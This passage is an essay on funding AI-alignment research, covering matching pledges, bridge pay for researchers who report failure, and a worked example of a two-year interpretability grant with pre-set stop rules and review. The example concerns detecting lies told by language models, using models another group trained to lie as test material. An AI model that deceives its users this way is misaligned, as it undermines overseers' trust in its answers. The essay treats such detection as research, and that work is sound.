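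The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) encourages outside funding without requiring it. Its matching pledges add money to what other donors give by a deadline, for example $2 for every $1. Under SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a recipient can exclude donors from the match, such as a large regular one, which makes the match a better test of new support. But a generous match weakens the test, because a donor whose $1 leads to $3 of work may give even if they think that work is worth only $1.50. As with start-ups, a missing co-funder justifies a closer review but not automatic closure.

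### Helping people to stop

A researcher who reports that a project has failed may lose their income. Suppose one earns $8,000 a month and has a year left on a grant that the funder can end with six weeks' notice. The researcher would earn $96,000 by staying quiet, but only $12,000 if they reported the failure and the funder ended the grant, and they would then have to find another job. Six months of bridge pay would cut the loss from $84,000 to $36,000, and letting the researcher spend the rest of the year on a better question would eliminate it.

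Evidence from drug companies suggests that funders should reward a well-run test, not simply the decision to stop. Alignment funders can often tell whether an experiment was well run, because other researchers can check the data and code. For theory, they need an expert who can tell a serious attempt from a weak one. Funders could pay the bridge money once the researcher has published what they tried and why it failed. They could also count that write-up as a good result when the researcher next applies.

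There is precedent for exit funding, but not for tying it to an honest negative result. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough for roughly a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*. Under the DSIT agreement, by contrast, the department does not cover the cost of moving or dismissing staff if the grant ends.

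Funding people instead of single projects goes further, because researchers can then drop an idea without asking for new money. The Howard Hughes programme is encouraging evidence for this approach, but it chose scientists with strong records, and many applicants in alignment have little record to judge because the field is young. UK AISI also ties its grants closely to a project and an employer, and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

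Funding one person for a long time can itself become escalation of commitment, especially when funders and researchers are friends. Reviews every two or three years would help, as long as they consider which ideas the researcher dropped and why, as well as what succeeded. Funders could reserve long-term support for people who have shown good judgement on a smaller grant, and set aside money for newcomers.

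### A two-year interpretability grant

Suppose three researchers ask for $1.2 million over two years, or $50,000 a month. They want to use a language model's internal activity to detect lies that someone reading its answers would miss. Before the first payment, they and the funder write down:

- **Question:** does the detector catch lies that simpler methods miss?
- **Comparison:** the best simple methods available on the day of the test, including an AI model that reads the answers.
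- **Test:** models that another group has trained to lie, which the team has not seen before.
- **Forecast:** a 40% chance that the detector is useful, and a value of $3 million to the funder if it is.
- **Ending:** the work stops if the detector catches fewer than one in ten of the lies that the simple methods miss, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest answers.
- **People:** if the work stops, salaries continue for at least six months, or for the full two years if the reviewer accepts a new question.

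Someone who did not recommend the grant leads the first review in month nine. The reviewer first checks that the test was fair, including whether the models really lied and whether the team put enough effort into the simple methods. The reviewer then considers the result and whether the question still matters, but not the amount already spent or the number of papers published.

Suppose a useful detector would pass this test 80% of the time, and a useless one 25% of the time.

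| Result | Chance that the detector is useful | Expected value | Cost of the last 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 68% | $2.04 million | $0.75 million |
| Fail | 15% | $0.45 million | $0.75 million |

The funder should continue after a pass and end this line of work after a failure. To justify continuing after a failure, it would have to value a working detector at about $5 million. Nobody can look up the right figure, so a disappointed funder could easily persuade itself that $5 million had been reasonable all along. Writing down $3 million at the start would make that change visible, and the funder would have to explain it.

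After a failure, the team spends three months publishing its results, data and code and looking for a new question. If the reviewer thinks the new question is worth the money, the team spends the remaining year on it. If not, the funder pays the team's salaries for another three months and saves $450,000. If the test itself was faulty, the team may repeat it once, with new models but the same threshold.

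A theory grant needs a different kind of review because there may be nothing to test by month nine. Suppose a team wants to prove that a person can reliably judge a debate between two AI systems more capable than they are. Its first proof relies on an assumption that no real system meets, so the milestone is to find out whether the team can prove the result without it. An outside theorist would examine the partial proofs and look for counterexamples. A counterexample showing that the result needs the assumption would end the work. Nine months without an answer would lower the estimated odds of success but would not be reason enough to stop.

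### The costs of frequent review

Monthly reports favour work that produces something every month. One of UK AISI's first 60 grants went to a team including Dirk Bergemann, co-author of the research-funding model described earlier, to apply the economics of incentives to controlling AI. Such work could go months without a measurable result and still be worthwhile. A funder can review theory less often, or set aside part of its budget for work without milestones. The funder would then discover some failures later, but that is better than pushing every applicant towards small experiments.

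Researchers also need a secure income. Lundin points out that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. UK AISI now pays monthly instead of on completion to help smaller organisations with cash flow, but a team must still cover its costs before the money arrives. A review every nine months with six months' protection for salaries would give people more security than a two-year contract that the funder can end in six weeks.

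People who leave a small field may not come back. Suppose ending a project creates a 30% chance that a researcher leaves, and replacing them would cost $400,000. Stopping then has an expected cost of $120,000. If $48,000 of bridge funding cut the chance of leaving to 10%, the total expected cost would fall to $88,000. Continuing a failing project to retain the researcher would then make sense only if it lost less than $88,000. The loss to the field may also be smaller than this estimate, since some people who join AI companies continue alignment work there. Coefficient Giving hopes to persuade others to leave those companies and start new projects.

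Fast progress in AI can make a question pointless before a grant ends. A new model may make the method unnecessary, or behave so differently from older ones that the planned test is no longer very informative. Comparing a method with the best alternative on the day of the test, as in the example, solves part of this problem. The funder can also let the team request an early review when a much more capable model comes out. It is then sensible to change the question, provided someone outside the team agrees and records why.

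Short timelines are a good reason to fund promising teams quickly, but they also make it worse to keep funding work that is failing. If researchers have only four years to influence how companies build a technology, a wasted year uses up a quarter of that time. A funder that speeds up its first grants should therefore also speed up its reviews and hire enough people to do them.
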